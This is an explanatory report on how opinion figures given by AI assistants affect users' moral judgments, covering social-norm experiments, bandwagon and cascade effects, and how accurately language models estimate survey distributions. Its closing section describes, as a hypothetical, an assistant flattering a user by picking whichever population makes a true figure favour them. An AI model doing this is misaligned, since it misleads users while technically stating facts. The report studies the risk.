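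Conformity is an unlikely explanation, because few partisans want to fit in with the other party. More plausibly, people were willing to use unfair tactics because they expected the other side to, and they became less willing when they learned that it mostly wouldn't. From a figure like this, the user learns a fact about other people that bears on how to treat them, so there is little reason to worry about following a majority. The same is true when a user wants to know how the partner's family would take the news about the inheritance.

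### Large errors about climate change, small effects

Climate change is the best-studied recent case of people underestimating a majority. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed people in 125 countries, and 69% said they would give 1% of their income to tackle climate change, according to Our World in Data. They guessed, on average, that 43% of others in their country would. People underestimated the true share in every country.

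Correcting such errors has had mixed results:

| Experiment | Mistaken belief | Effect of learning the true figure |
|---|---|---|
| Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024), in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*; 6,000 US adults in three groups | 79% think Americans should try to fight global warming; the average guess was 61% | Donations to a climate charity rose by $16 out of a possible $450 |
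| Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*; 3,653 adults in 11 countries | People underestimated belief in human-caused climate change by 7.5 to 20.8 points | Believers became very slightly more willing to voice their opinion (0.05 standard deviations), but no more willing to change their lifestyle or support government action |
| Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations*; about 8,000 adults in 42 countries | How many people call climate change a global emergency | No significant overall change in climate beliefs, support for policies, willingness to share information or effort to get trees planted |

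The estimates from the 42 countries are precise enough to rule out large effects. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief in climate change rose by 0.9 points and support for policies by 0.6, with likely upper limits of about 2.0 and 1.6. These averages may hide some variation, since both measures rose by about two points in countries with looser social norms and not at all in stricter ones. But Acierno and colleagues had predicted the reverse, and the difference between the two groups of countries was no longer statistically significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

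Geiger and colleagues tested whether people believed the figures they were shown, using 219 people in Brazil, where 88% believe that humans are at least partly responsible for climate change. Among believers, those who had seen this figure later guessed that 73% of Brazilians agreed, on average, while those who hadn't seen it guessed 64%. The message therefore partly corrected people's guesses, but in the main experiment it hardly affected anything else. Geiger and colleagues also point out that many earlier experiments used invented majorities, which may have made corrections look more effective than they would be with real figures.

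Showing people a figure had a much larger effect in Riyadh, probably because most of the Saudi men already held the majority view and were kept from acting on it by fear of their neighbors' disapproval. Neighbors can also see whether a man's wife has a job. Eating less meat, by contrast, has drawbacks that remain whatever other people think. If this explanation is right, opinion figures will help most with questions on which people hold back for fear of how others would react. Some of the moral questions that users bring to assistants are like this, such as whether to admit to a secret, but many are not.

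### Using oneself as a data point

People's guesses about others also depend on their own views. In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought most other students would too, and those who refused thought most would refuse. This is the false consensus effect, in which people who hold a view estimate it to be more common than people who reject it do.

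The effect often occurs together with pluralistic ignorance, in which people think their view is *less* common than it is, though the two may seem contradictory. In the American survey, 79% of people thought that Americans should try to fight global warming, but the average guess of that share was 61%. The average would be the same if, for example, everyone in the majority guessed 65% and everyone else guessed 46%. Both groups would then underestimate the size of the majority, but people in the majority would still give the higher guess.

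Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that some of this is rational. A person who knows nothing else about a group they belong to still knows one member's opinion, their own. The rule that best matched people's inferences in the game-show experiments was to add one to the votes in favor and two to the total. Applying that rule to this single vote, someone who holds the view should estimate its share as (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67%, and someone who rejects it should estimate (0 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 33%. A gap of 33 percentage points between the two groups therefore needn't involve any mistake.

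But people rely too much on their own answer when estimating how many others agree. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement showed in 1994 that this bias persisted after they had explained it to participants and given them feedback on how many people really agreed. It persisted even when participants knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same answer. By Dawes's reasoning, a participant's own answer should then hardly change the estimate. If all 20 reject a statement, someone who accepts it should estimate its support at 2/23, or 9%, and someone who rejects it at 1/23, or 4%. Participants also gave their own answer more weight than another person's, although each is a single data point.

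So the user who hid the inheritance will probably overestimate how many people would see nothing wrong with that, and may not fully accept a figure that shows otherwise. People with unusual views have the most to learn from such figures. Geiger and colleagues cite an Australian study in which people who denied that the climate was changing vastly overestimated how many others agreed with them.

### Relief for one user, pressure for another

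In cases of pluralistic ignorance, people wrongly believe that most others disagree with them, so showing them the true figure sounds liberating. But the same figure can put pressure on people who learn from it that they are in the minority.

Suppose two users have each hidden an inheritance and guess that 30% of people would call this wrong. Both then learn that the figure is 62%. One has felt bad about the secret for years but said nothing, because friends joke that everyone has a private account and objecting seemed naive. The figure removes a reason for this user to keep quiet about a judgment they had already made. The other user thinks the secret is fine because their grandmother asked for secrecy, and had assumed that most people would understand. This user now faces a majority they didn't know disagreed with them.

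The second user has some reason to reconsider, perhaps more than someone who had never guessed what others thought. In the earlier example with correlated errors, a user who sees the figure should go from a 25% probability that the secret was wrong to about 34%. But suppose the 25% already relied on an imagined 70 to 30 majority in the secret's favor. The user should then remove that imagined support and also count the new evidence, ending up at about 52%. The same change of mind can therefore be too large for one user but right for another who was more mistaken about the crowd. Few people could say how much their confidence had depended on such a guess.

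In the study of 96 controversies, most people who learned that their view was less common than they had thought still held it. Behavior may be easier to change. Sixty-five of the Saudi men opposed women working outside the home, and they had underestimated their neighbors' support for it by more than the other men had. Learning the true number raised their sign-up rate by an estimated 11 percentage points, from about 11%, but the group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. Bursztyn and colleagues note that these men may have changed their minds, or kept their opinion and acted against it to protect their reputation.

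In the American climate experiment, skeptics responded more strongly than other people to learning how many Americans try to fight global warming. Those who denied human-caused climate change gave $142 less than those who believed in it, and the information narrowed this gap by 27%. Andre and colleagues regard this as promising, because skeptics are hard to persuade and polarization fell. It looks less reassuring if people should judge for themselves, because a skeptic who gave more could have taken the majority as evidence or just not wanted to seem selfish, and we can't tell which from the size of the donation.

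People in the minority can also feel relief if the majority is smaller than they feared. A third user might think the secret was fine and assume that 90% of people would condemn it. The 62% figure still puts this user in the minority, but 38% of people agree with them, rather than the 10% they expected. Schroeder and Prentice cite Asch's finding that a single dissenter sharply reduces a group's power to make people conform.

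### When a correction weakens good behavior

Mistaken beliefs about others sometimes do good. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007), in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*, told Californian households how much energy their neighborhood used on average. Households above the average cut back, but those below it used more. In this boomerang effect, people who learn that they are doing better than most move towards the average. The effect disappeared when the researchers added a message of approval for using less energy.

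Norm messages can also backfire for other reasons. *Impacts of ecosystem service message framing and dynamic social norms* reports that advertisements for restoring tropical forests attracted less support when they included a message that a growing number of people backed the cause. The message ended with "Will you join them?", and the researchers suspect that some readers found this controlling.

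The Californian households learned what others did, not what others approved of, so the boomerang effect may be weaker for figures about opinions, but it could still occur. For example, a person who has just inherited money may be tempted to hide it, but believe that 90% of people would think this wrong. If an assistant accurately reports that the figure is 62%, it removes part of what was keeping the person honest. However, the climate experiment in the US offers some evidence against this worry. People who learned that the majority was smaller than they had thought did not donate less. They gave slightly more, though the difference could be due to chance.

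A correction can relieve a user, put pressure on them or weaken their resolve, depending on their own view and what they had assumed others think. An assistant that volunteers "62% say yes" usually has neither piece of information. It could ask the user for both before giving the figure, as the researchers in Riyadh did.

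## How popularity feeds on itself when many people see the same figure

An assistant that tells a million users "62% say yes" may change the result of the next survey. If slightly more of those users join the majority than leave it, the next figure might be 64%, which may shift users again. An effect too small to matter for any one person could then grow with each survey. Whether it grows depends on how people respond to each new figure. Most of the evidence comes from opinion polls, online votes and song downloads rather than moral questions.

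### Following the leader and backing the underdog

In the bandwagon effect, a view gains support because people see that it is popular or gaining ground. Political scientists have studied it mainly in elections, where a candidate may win votes because they lead the polls. The underdog effect is the opposite, a shift towards whoever is behind. *Bandwagon Effect* (Schmitt-Beck, 2016) reports that careful studies have found bandwagon effects, but that these are usually weak and depend on the circumstances.

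Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, asked 234 Americans how likely they would be to vote for each of three policies. They then gave each person a random figure between 20% and 80% as the share of Americans who supported the policy, and asked again. Raising the displayed share from 20% to 80% raised people's own support by about 8 points out of 100. The increase was 13.5 points for free trade, 6.3 for withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and 3.5 for public financing of elections, and only the free trade result was significant on its own. Free trade didn't divide people by party, and more people started near the middle of the scale on that issue. People with strong initial views moved least on all three policies.

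The effect persists when money is at stake. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (Farjam, 2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between political organizations. Showing them polls raised votes for the most popular option by an average of 7%. In *Social conformity or attitude persistence?* (Farjam and Loxbo, 2024), Americans donated to opposing sides of seven very contentious issues. Polls led moderates to abandon minority positions, while most people with extreme views kept theirs.

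Oktar and Lombrozo note that field studies have more mixed results than experiments. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) describes two natural experiments with opposite results. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical glitches meant some people voted after officials had announced early results, and the leading candidates gained. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where voters could still see polls.

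One explanation is that the bandwagon and underdog effects occur at once and partly cancel out. Lammers and colleagues followed 1,007 Polish voters through the 2019 parliamentary election. Those who knew less about politics were more likely to switch to a leading party, and those who cared more about equality were more likely to switch to a trailing one. Simulated elections in the US and the EU confirmed that both factors matter. The bandwagon effect seemed to come from an assumption that the majority is usually right, and the wish to be on the winning side did not explain it. Concern for equality probably does less to protect a minority view about inheritances, because people don't feel sorry for an opinion as they might for a losing party.

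The size of the majority may matter too. *Economic shock and the erosion of COVID-19 precautionary behavior in Canada* describes an experiment in which polls increased how long people expected to follow health precautions by 0.13 standard deviations. The polls showed a divided public on avoiding in-person contact, and they had no clear effect on how long people expected to avoid it.

### Why an error in a poll can fade

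The effect Rothschild and Malhotra measured seems too small to produce the cascades of opinion they conclude polls can cause. A 60-point difference in the displayed figure raised support by 8.1 points, or about 0.135 points for every point displayed. If a poll overstated support by 20 points, a new group of people who saw it would answer about 2.7 points too high, a third group who saw the second group's result would answer about 0.4 points too high, and the error would soon vanish. It would fade even at the higher rate for free trade, because an error can grow this way only if people move by more than a point for each point displayed.

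This calculation assumes that people respond at the same rate at every level of support, and that each person sees only one figure. But Arnesen, Johannesson and colleagues (2017) tested such a chain directly in Norway and also found no cascade. In *Do Polls Influence Opinions?*, they asked successive groups of 425 people about Syrian refugees and compulsory measles vaccination. In each group, some people saw a pie chart of the previous group's answers, and the rest saw no chart. The first chart used only 10 to 15 answers, so it was likely to be quite inaccurate.

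For refugees, the first chart showed 40% in favor of accepting more. Of the people who saw it, 52% were in favor. The next group saw that 52% figure, and 61% of them were in favor. Support therefore moved away from the misleading first poll, and no group differed significantly from the people who had seen no chart. For vaccination, the first chart showed 93% in favor. People who saw the charts agreed slightly more than people who saw none, but the difference could have been due to chance.

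The experiment gives stronger evidence against a runaway loop on these two issues than against a small effect. If half of each group saw a chart, only differences of roughly nine or ten points would have been distinguishable from chance. The charts also reduced the number of people who gave the neutral answer by 25% to 29%, a change the averages don't show. Seeing a poll seems to have led some undecided people to take a side.

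### Information cascades

Popularity can also mislead people who are reasoning well. In an information cascade, people see what others decided but not why, and sensibly follow them instead of their own judgment. Suppose people judge the inheritance case one after another. Each has a private hunch that is right two times out of three and can see all the earlier verdicts.

1. The first two people both have the hunch that the secret was wrong, and say so.
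2. The third has the hunch that it was fine. But two hunches outweigh one, so the third person also says "wrong".
3. The fourth realizes that the third would have said "wrong" either way, so that verdict adds nothing. The fourth is in the same position as the third and gives the same answer.
4. Everyone after them does the same.

If people go with their own hunch whenever the evidence is tied, a cascade starts as soon as one side leads by two, and everyone after that follows the majority whatever their own hunch. A count of 100 to 0 therefore reflects only the first two people's hunches. The cascade starts on the mistaken side one time in five, whereas a majority of 101 people who judged separately would be mistaken less than one time in a thousand.

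*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports that mistaken majorities tend to correct themselves in experiments where the theory predicts a lasting mistake. People who trust their own hunches add new information, and a few of them can break a cascade. *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* found, using a story about a vote on airplane designs, that people can also recognize cascades by considering who spoke first and how much status that speaker had. An assistant's percentage doesn't show the order in which people answered, so users can't make this check.

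### Songs, comments and estimates

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the best-known experiment on how early popularity affects later popularity. More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw no download counts. The researchers divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" and showed them how often others in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero, but different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs, as measured by downloads among people who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could finish almost anywhere. Popular songs also led the rest by more when people could see the counts.

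Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) tested how a single vote affects later ones by randomly giving some of about 101,000 new comments on a social news site a false upvote or downvote. The upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final score by 25% on average. Readers largely corrected the false downvotes by voting those comments up. Support was therefore easier to fake than disapproval, at least for comments, where readers lose nothing by being kind. It is unclear whether a verdict of "wrong" is more like an upvote or a downvote.

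Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions about matters such as Swiss crime statistics, and each student gave five estimates per question. When the students could see one another's estimates between rounds, their answers became much more alike and they became more confident, but the group's overall estimate did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* similarly describes how a crowd with a shared bias gathers more tightly around the wrong value and appears to agree.

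Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola replied in 2017 that social influence can also make a crowd more accurate. They placed 1,360 people in networks where each person saw only some of the others' estimates. When everyone had equally many connections, the group's average estimate improved, because people who were further from the truth tended to revise more. When one person was connected to everybody, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 people and found that whether influence helps depends on the spread of people's first estimates as well as on the network.

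Like the person at the center of Becker's network, an assistant reaches everyone, but it reports the crowd's opinion rather than its own. The loss of variety seen in these experiments could well occur with moral questions too. There is less reason to expect the gain in accuracy, because it depends on people who are further from the truth being more willing to change their answers, and nobody has shown this for people with mistaken moral views.

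### When a small lead lasts

In some of these experiments an accidental lead survived, and in others it disappeared. Gelastopoulos and colleagues explain the difference by comparing an option's current share with the share of newcomers who choose it. If an option has 80% support but only 60% of newcomers choose it, its share falls. An option that most people would not have chosen on their own can keep a lead only if the share of newcomers who choose it is higher than its current share.

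Popularity is most likely to feed on itself when people care about which option is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Gelastopoulos and colleagues define the marginal majority effect, M, as the jump in the probability of choosing an option when its share goes from just below half to just above. They compare M with d, the gap between the two options' appeal when they are equally popular. If M is larger than d, the less appealing option can stay ahead indefinitely.

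Suppose that if opinion looked evenly split, 55% of people would call the hidden inheritance wrong and 45% would not, so d is 0.10. Suppose also that people are 20 percentage points more likely to choose a verdict when it is barely ahead than when it is barely behind, so M is 0.20. If "not wrong" gets ahead by luck, about 55% of newcomers will choose it, which sustains its lead. The theory implies that "not wrong" would end up ahead at least 13% of the time, even though more people would have rejected it on their own.

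Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this rule against three earlier experiments with many separate trials. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one trial on 28 of the 29 questions where M was larger than d, and on only five of the other 26. In one experiment, mostly about taste, researchers gave the less appealing option a false head start of about 110 to 10, but it lost its lead on all seven questions.

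The experiment closest to moral opinion had the opposite result. American Democrats and Republicans said whether they agreed with 20 statements on social issues after learning which party's supporters had agreed more so far, but not by how much. On 19 of the statements, the party that was naturally less supportive became the more supportive in at least one trial. Withholding the percentages made these reversals easier, because a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of 40, and people who went against their party didn't visibly shrink it. An assistant that says "most people think this was wrong" also hides the size of the majority. Saying "52%" lets users see how slim it is, although small majorities also had extra influence in experiments that displayed the numbers.

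### A worked loop

The experiments mostly used new people in each round, but an assistant's users may come back and see an updated figure. Suppose that in each round, everyone sees which verdict is ahead, 10% of the people in the minority switch to the majority, and 3% of the people in the majority switch away. If x is the majority's share, its share in the next round is:

x − 0.03x + 0.10(1 − x)

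A majority of 60% loses 1.8 points and gains 4 in one round, which brings it to 62.2%. The next round brings it to 64.1%. Growth slows as the minority shrinks, and stops when the majority's gains equal its losses, at 10/13 or about 77%. In general, the majority grows until the ratio of majority to minority equals the ratio of the two switching rates, here 10 to 3.

Near 50%, a small change in the starting share can have a large effect. If 51% of people initially say "wrong", that share tends towards 77%, but if 49% do, it tends towards 23%. A two-point difference, which could be due to who happened to answer the first survey, grows to 54 points.

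The rates are invented. Their ratio resembles that between the judgments that weakened among minority and majority members in the Reddit experiment, but most of those people kept their verdict, and nobody saw a second figure. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Final share saying "wrong", starting at 60% | Starting at 49% |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rates of 10% and 3%, repeated indefinitely | 77% | 23% |
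| Each person sees a figure only once | 62% | 46% |
| Only a quarter of people on each side ever switch, at four times the rates | 64% | 43% |
| In each round, newcomers with the original split replace a fifth of the people | 66% | 40% |
| The chance of switching is proportional to the share who disagree | 60% | 49% |

In the third row, only a quarter of the people are willing to switch, at rates of 40% and 12%. This gives overall rates of 10% and 3%, so the first round matches the basic loop. Eventually, the people willing to switch run out. An experiment that shows people one figure once can't determine whether the final majority would be 64% or 77%, but the high rates of persistence in earlier experiments make 64% more plausible.

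The last row has no feedback loop. Suppose opinion is split 60–40, and 6% of the minority and 4% of the majority switch sides. Each group loses 2.4% of the whole population to the other, so on average the split stays the same, even though dissenters are more likely to switch. Because the majority is 1.5 times as large as the minority, it grows only if dissenters switch at more than 1.5 times the majority's rate.

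### One figure for everyone

In the music experiment, an accidental hit in one world had no effect on the other seven, and the researchers could tell it was an accident by comparing the worlds. Before assistants, people mostly learned what others thought from friends, colleagues and local gossip, which also vary from place to place. *A normative theory of luck* suggests that when influence stays within such local networks, a crowd can be wrong in particular places but still right overall. If a hundred towns start near 50–50 on the inheritance question, some will tip towards "wrong" and others towards "not wrong", and the mistakes will partly cancel. If everyone consults the same assistant, the towns may all tip the same way, and there will be no independent group to compare them with.

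A later survey records opinions that the earlier figure helped to form. Suppose the share of 100 people who say "wrong" has risen from 62 to 77 only because people saw earlier figures. The majority's lead has grown from 24 people to 54, which looks like much stronger evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about secrets or money. Even if each user gave the figure the right weight, the next survey counts the same evidence again, because the assistant has made people's opinions depend on one another. Surveying people who haven't seen the figure would avoid this, but they become harder to find as more people use the assistant.

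The figure can grow even if nobody changes their mind. Farjam and Loxbo found that polls generally made people with minority views less active. If 10% of a 40% minority stop answering surveys or posting comments, the majority's share of those who remain rises from 60% to 62.5%, a slightly larger rise than in the first round of the loop. People who think they are outnumbered keep quiet, which makes them look even more outnumbered. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this the spiral of silence in 1974.

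A few commenters can influence many readers. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed posts from a racial justice organization to about a million Facebook users. The posts had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments, or one of each. Opposing comments raised clicks and reactions. In a separate survey experiment, similar comments made readers' attitudes less progressive and cut their donations to the organization by 7.2%. Real users wrote the comments, but they weren't typical users, because people in conservative areas commented more often and their comments were overwhelmingly negative. An assistant that counts comments to estimate public opinion could pass on the same imbalance to a much larger audience.

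### Whether divisions narrow or widen

If everyone moves towards one majority, disagreement should shrink. Kurschilgen (2023) tested this in *Moral awareness polarizes people's fairness judgments*. Participants divided money between themselves and another person, and could pay to make the outcome more equal or to increase the total. Some first saw which option most earlier participants had chosen and how large that majority was. This did not significantly change how divided participants were. Asking people beforehand what they found morally right increased polarization by 33%, because some then gave up money for equality and others for a larger total.

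The earlier participants had mostly chosen selfishly, so following them would have meant keeping more money rather than adopting a shared idea of fairness. A majority's moral judgment might have more influence. Still, the result shows that wider disagreement does not necessarily mean something has gone wrong, since here it came from people consulting their own principles.

There is little evidence that displayed opinions widen divisions by driving people away from views they dislike. The review *Opinion dynamics* (2025) reports that experiments have not reliably found people moving away from a distant or disliked source. *Polarization on Social Media* found that people mostly moved towards the opinions they saw, with weak evidence of them moving away only when the disagreement was very large.

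Showing each group its own majority is more likely to cause division, as the experiment with Democrats and Republicans suggests. In the earlier example, 80% of people in couples who pool their money say "wrong", compared with 44% of those in couples who keep separate accounts. If each group sees only its own figure and the basic loop applies, those shares tend towards 77% and 23%, and the gap grows from 36 points to 54. If both groups see the combined 62%, both tend towards 77% and the gap disappears. A figure for people like the user is more relevant to the user's case, but over many rounds it could widen the gap between the groups. The combined figure could erase a difference that may have had good reasons.

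## Whether the figures assistants give are accurate

So far, we have assumed that the 62% reflects what some group of people really thinks. But an assistant could also get that number by misquoting a survey, counting forum comments or guessing from its training data, and the user would read the same sentence each time. If the number is wrong, even a user who gives it the right weight will be misled.

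### How the 62% could have been another number

The numbers here are invented, but they show how each of the five stages of aggregation could have changed the result:

- Sampling: If 100 randomly chosen people divide 62 to 38, the margin of error is about 10 points either way. A larger sample reduces that error, but not the error from asking the wrong people, such as forum members who enjoy judging strangers.
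- Measurement: Suppose 14 of the 62 and six of the 38 would have preferred to answer "it depends". A survey with that option would find 48% for "wrong", 32% for "not wrong" and 20% for "it depends", so no answer would have a majority.
- Collection: If eight of the 62 condemned the secret only because an interviewer was listening, an anonymous survey would give 54%. Online surveys have a different problem, because, as Oktar and Lombrozo warn, some answers now come from AI programs. If ten of the 100 answers did, and all ten were "not wrong", then 62 of the 90 real people condemned the secret, which is 69%.
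- Summarization: Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole can also say that everyone is at fault, that nobody is, or that they need more information. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept only the two main verdicts when they built a dataset from the forum. If 50 of 100 commenters say "wrong", 31 say "not wrong" and 19 say something else, dropping the 19 gives 50/81, or 62%, although only half of the commenters condemned the user.
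- Presentation: "Nearly two-thirds" may make 62% sound larger than "about six in ten" does. Even small differences in format can matter. Oktar and Lombrozo report that a rating of "3.8/5" can seem worse than the same rating drawn as stars, because people focus on the first digit.

### Whose opinion it is

The choice of reference population matters most, because it can reverse the majority. Most people in Sweden accept homosexuality, for example, and most people in Nigeria don't, so an average of the two countries would describe neither one. Age groups could differ over the inheritance if older people grew up expecting couples to share one account. A forum can also differ from the public. Russo and colleagues collected verdicts from r/AmItheAsshole, where readers hear only the poster's side, and about 63% of them cleared the poster. A random sample of adults who also heard from the partner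 might well have been harsher.

Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, measured how well one population's answer predicts another's. Another population's real answer to the same question was worth only ten respondents, meaning its average squared error equaled that of a random sample of ten people. If the true share is 62%, an estimate this accurate would typically be off by about 15 points, enough to make the majority look like a minority.

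The same problem arises within a country. Across 20 groups of Americans, the overall US result estimated a group's views as accurately, on average, as a survey of 15 of its members. For broad groups such as men and women, it was as accurate as a survey of 179 members, so groups with more distinctive views must have brought the average down.

Without a named population, nobody could even show that the 62% was wrong.

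### A survey, a tally or an estimate

An assistant with web search may find a real survey. Bang and colleagues found that, for 44 questions a US poll repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents. That figure doesn't account for mistakes an assistant makes in finding or quoting the poll, and it assumes that a poll exists. Few pollsters ask about hidden inheritances, and a poll on whether couples should have joint accounts addresses a different question.

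For personal dilemmas, a tally of online comments is often easier to get, but it can be small. Russo and colleagues' dataset has 51,776 judgments on 1,618 dilemmas, or about 32 per dilemma. Even if those 32 people were a random sample, a share of 62% would have a margin of error of about 17 points.

If there is no survey to cite, the assistant has to estimate how many people agree from patterns in its training data. Saying that "62% of people surveyed" agree would then be false even if the number happened to be right, because no one was surveyed.

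### Scoring a reported figure

A simple way to score a figure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and the reported ones:

TV = ½ × Σ |true share − reported share|

Suppose 48% of people think the hiding was wrong, 40% think it wasn't and 12% are unsure, but the assistant reports 65%, 25% and 10%. The differences of 17, 15 and 2 points add up to 34, and the distance is half of that, 17 points. This means 17 of every 100 answers would have to move to another option to make the report correct. With only two options, the distance equals the error in either percentage.

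*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors with the error from assuming that every option is equally popular. In the example, someone who knew nothing about people's views and guessed equal thirds would be off by about 21 points. The assistant's error of 17 points is only about 20% smaller.

The distance doesn't show every kind of mistake. Reporting 65% instead of 48% creates a majority that doesn't exist, which seems worse than exaggerating a real majority by the same amount. Reporting 49% instead of 51% is only two points off but changes which side is ahead. Errors can also cancel out across groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, a model reverses two groups' shares, so the distance is zero overall but 60 points within each group. A fair score would therefore also record whether the assistant identified the most common answer and check the figures for each group.

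### How good the estimates are

Bang and colleagues asked 16 models, without web search, to estimate the answers to 961 questions from older surveys and 250 questions from new polls. The models can't have memorized the results of the new polls, which took place in October and November 2026, after the models' training. The best model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The last column of the table converts each result into a typical error for a true share of 62%, using √(0.62 × 0.38 / r).

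| Source of the figure | Worth in random respondents | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model's estimate, older surveys | 6 | 20 points |
| Another population's answer | 10 | 15 points |
| Overall US result, applied to one group | 15 | 13 points |
| Best model's estimate, older surveys | 23 | 10 points |
| Best model's estimate, new polls | 49 | 7 points |
| Same poll question, a few weeks earlier | 286 | 3 points |

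An error of 10 percentage points in an assistant's figure could affect users. In the Reddit experiment, the odds that a judgment weakened were about 1.6 times as high when the share of people who disagreed was 10 points larger, though this was only an association.

The errors are also uneven, with a tenth of the questions accounting for half of the best model's squared error. Its estimates are often close but occasionally far off, and a user can't tell which are which. Asking a second assistant hardly helps, because when the best model was off by more than five points, the second-best was off in the same direction 93% of the time. Even all 16 models combined were only as accurate as a sample of 25 respondents on the older surveys.

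Most of the new polls were about politics, and the evidence on private dilemmas is older and less encouraging. Russo and colleagues asked models for a verdict on each Reddit dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, then compared how the models' and humans' verdicts were split. GPT models were off by about 25 points on average and Claude models by 28. The models did well when people largely agreed, but on the most divided dilemmas the GPT models were off by about 34 points, often because they gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

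However, a model's own verdicts can differ from its estimate of what people think. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared the two in three models and found that the most likely answer differed between them on 37% of questions taken from an international survey. An assistant might therefore excuse the user while correctly reporting that most people wouldn't. The percentages models stated were still quite inaccurate, with an average error of 28.8 points from the group's views across six models and three sets of questions, two of which were chosen because groups disagree on them.

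Models do better on some subjects. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tested how well models predict people's estimates of how many of their compatriots would give money to fight climate change. Across 125 countries, Claude's predictions were off by about five points, or seven to eight points when it had only the country's name. An assistant might therefore be able to both estimate a common misperception and correct it.

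### Too much agreement or too little

Models can understate disagreement or slightly overstate it, depending on how they produce the figure. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tested GPT-4o mini on 84 policy questions. When asked 20 times to answer as a member of a group, the model gave answers that varied far less than real people's. When asked directly for the percentages, it gave slightly too much variation, an error about a tenth as large. The direct method was closer to the real distribution in 77% of cases. Liu and colleagues also found that stated percentages were a little too even, while the models' own answers were much too concentrated on one option.

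Newer models still give inaccurate figures when they simulate individual people. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), 43% of real respondents had a great deal of confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, but the simulated shares were 5% for GPT-5.4-mini, 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini's answers had only about a quarter of the real variance, though a conventional statistical model with the same information about each person also understated the variance.

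Simulated people can also be stereotypes. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that the traits assigned to simulated respondents explained 56% to 91% of the variation in their answers, compared with 9% to 24% for real people. An assistant that simulated "people with separate accounts" might therefore make them look much more alike than they are.

The figures are less accurate for some groups than for others. Hu and colleagues found the largest problems with religious and ideological groups, and Gong and colleagues with conservatives. On surveys of populations with less online presence, such as those in Africa and Latin America, even the best model in Bang and colleagues' tests was only as informative as 13 to 17 respondents. A model can also score well by coincidence. One model that had seen almost no Mongolian text matched Mongolians' answers better than it matched those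 of nearly all of 65 other countries and regions, because both its answers and the Mongolians' were spread almost evenly.

Assistants estimate a group's views much better when they are given real survey results for the whole population. When Bang and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 the overall US result and asked for the split within a group, its estimate was worth as much as answers from 163 members of that group, up from 27 without the result. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, gave national results to Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 and found errors of about three to six points for groups within European countries. (Imam's company sells a competing model.) An assistant describing "people like you" should therefore start from a real survey of the whole population if it can find one.

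### Whether a good match carries over

A developer could improve a model's estimates by training it on known survey results, but few surveys cover the dilemmas users ask about, so the improvement would have to carry over to new questions.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a small model on American survey answers and reduced its average error on unseen questions by about 40%. Training on one topic helped with nearly every other topic, but it helped most with closely related ones, such as trust in institutions after training on politics. The training also made the model worse at general-knowledge questions.

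Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, weighted a set of simulated respondents until their combined answers matched known survey results, without changing the model itself. On new questions from the same survey, this improved on ordinary prompting by 41%. Respondents created for one country could also work well for another, but less well on questions where the cultures differed most.

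Bang and colleagues' results suggest that even small differences between surveys matter. On their own, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as informative as answers from 30 respondents. Giving the model real answers to other questions from the same survey raised that number to 54, while giving it answers from other pollsters' surveys in the same week raised it only to 31. A model's accuracy on tariffs or elections is therefore weak evidence that it can estimate what people think about secrets between partners.

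### Flattery through the choice of group

Flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, could lead an assistant to give figures that are true but misleading. Suppose the couple share a budget but also have their own savings, so "people like you" could mean either people who pool their money or people who keep separate accounts. Using the shares from the earlier example, an assistant could truthfully tell the user that 56% of people with separate accounts see nothing wrong, and the partner that 80% of people who pool their money condemn it. It could also tell the user that "most people would understand", which gives no number or population to check.

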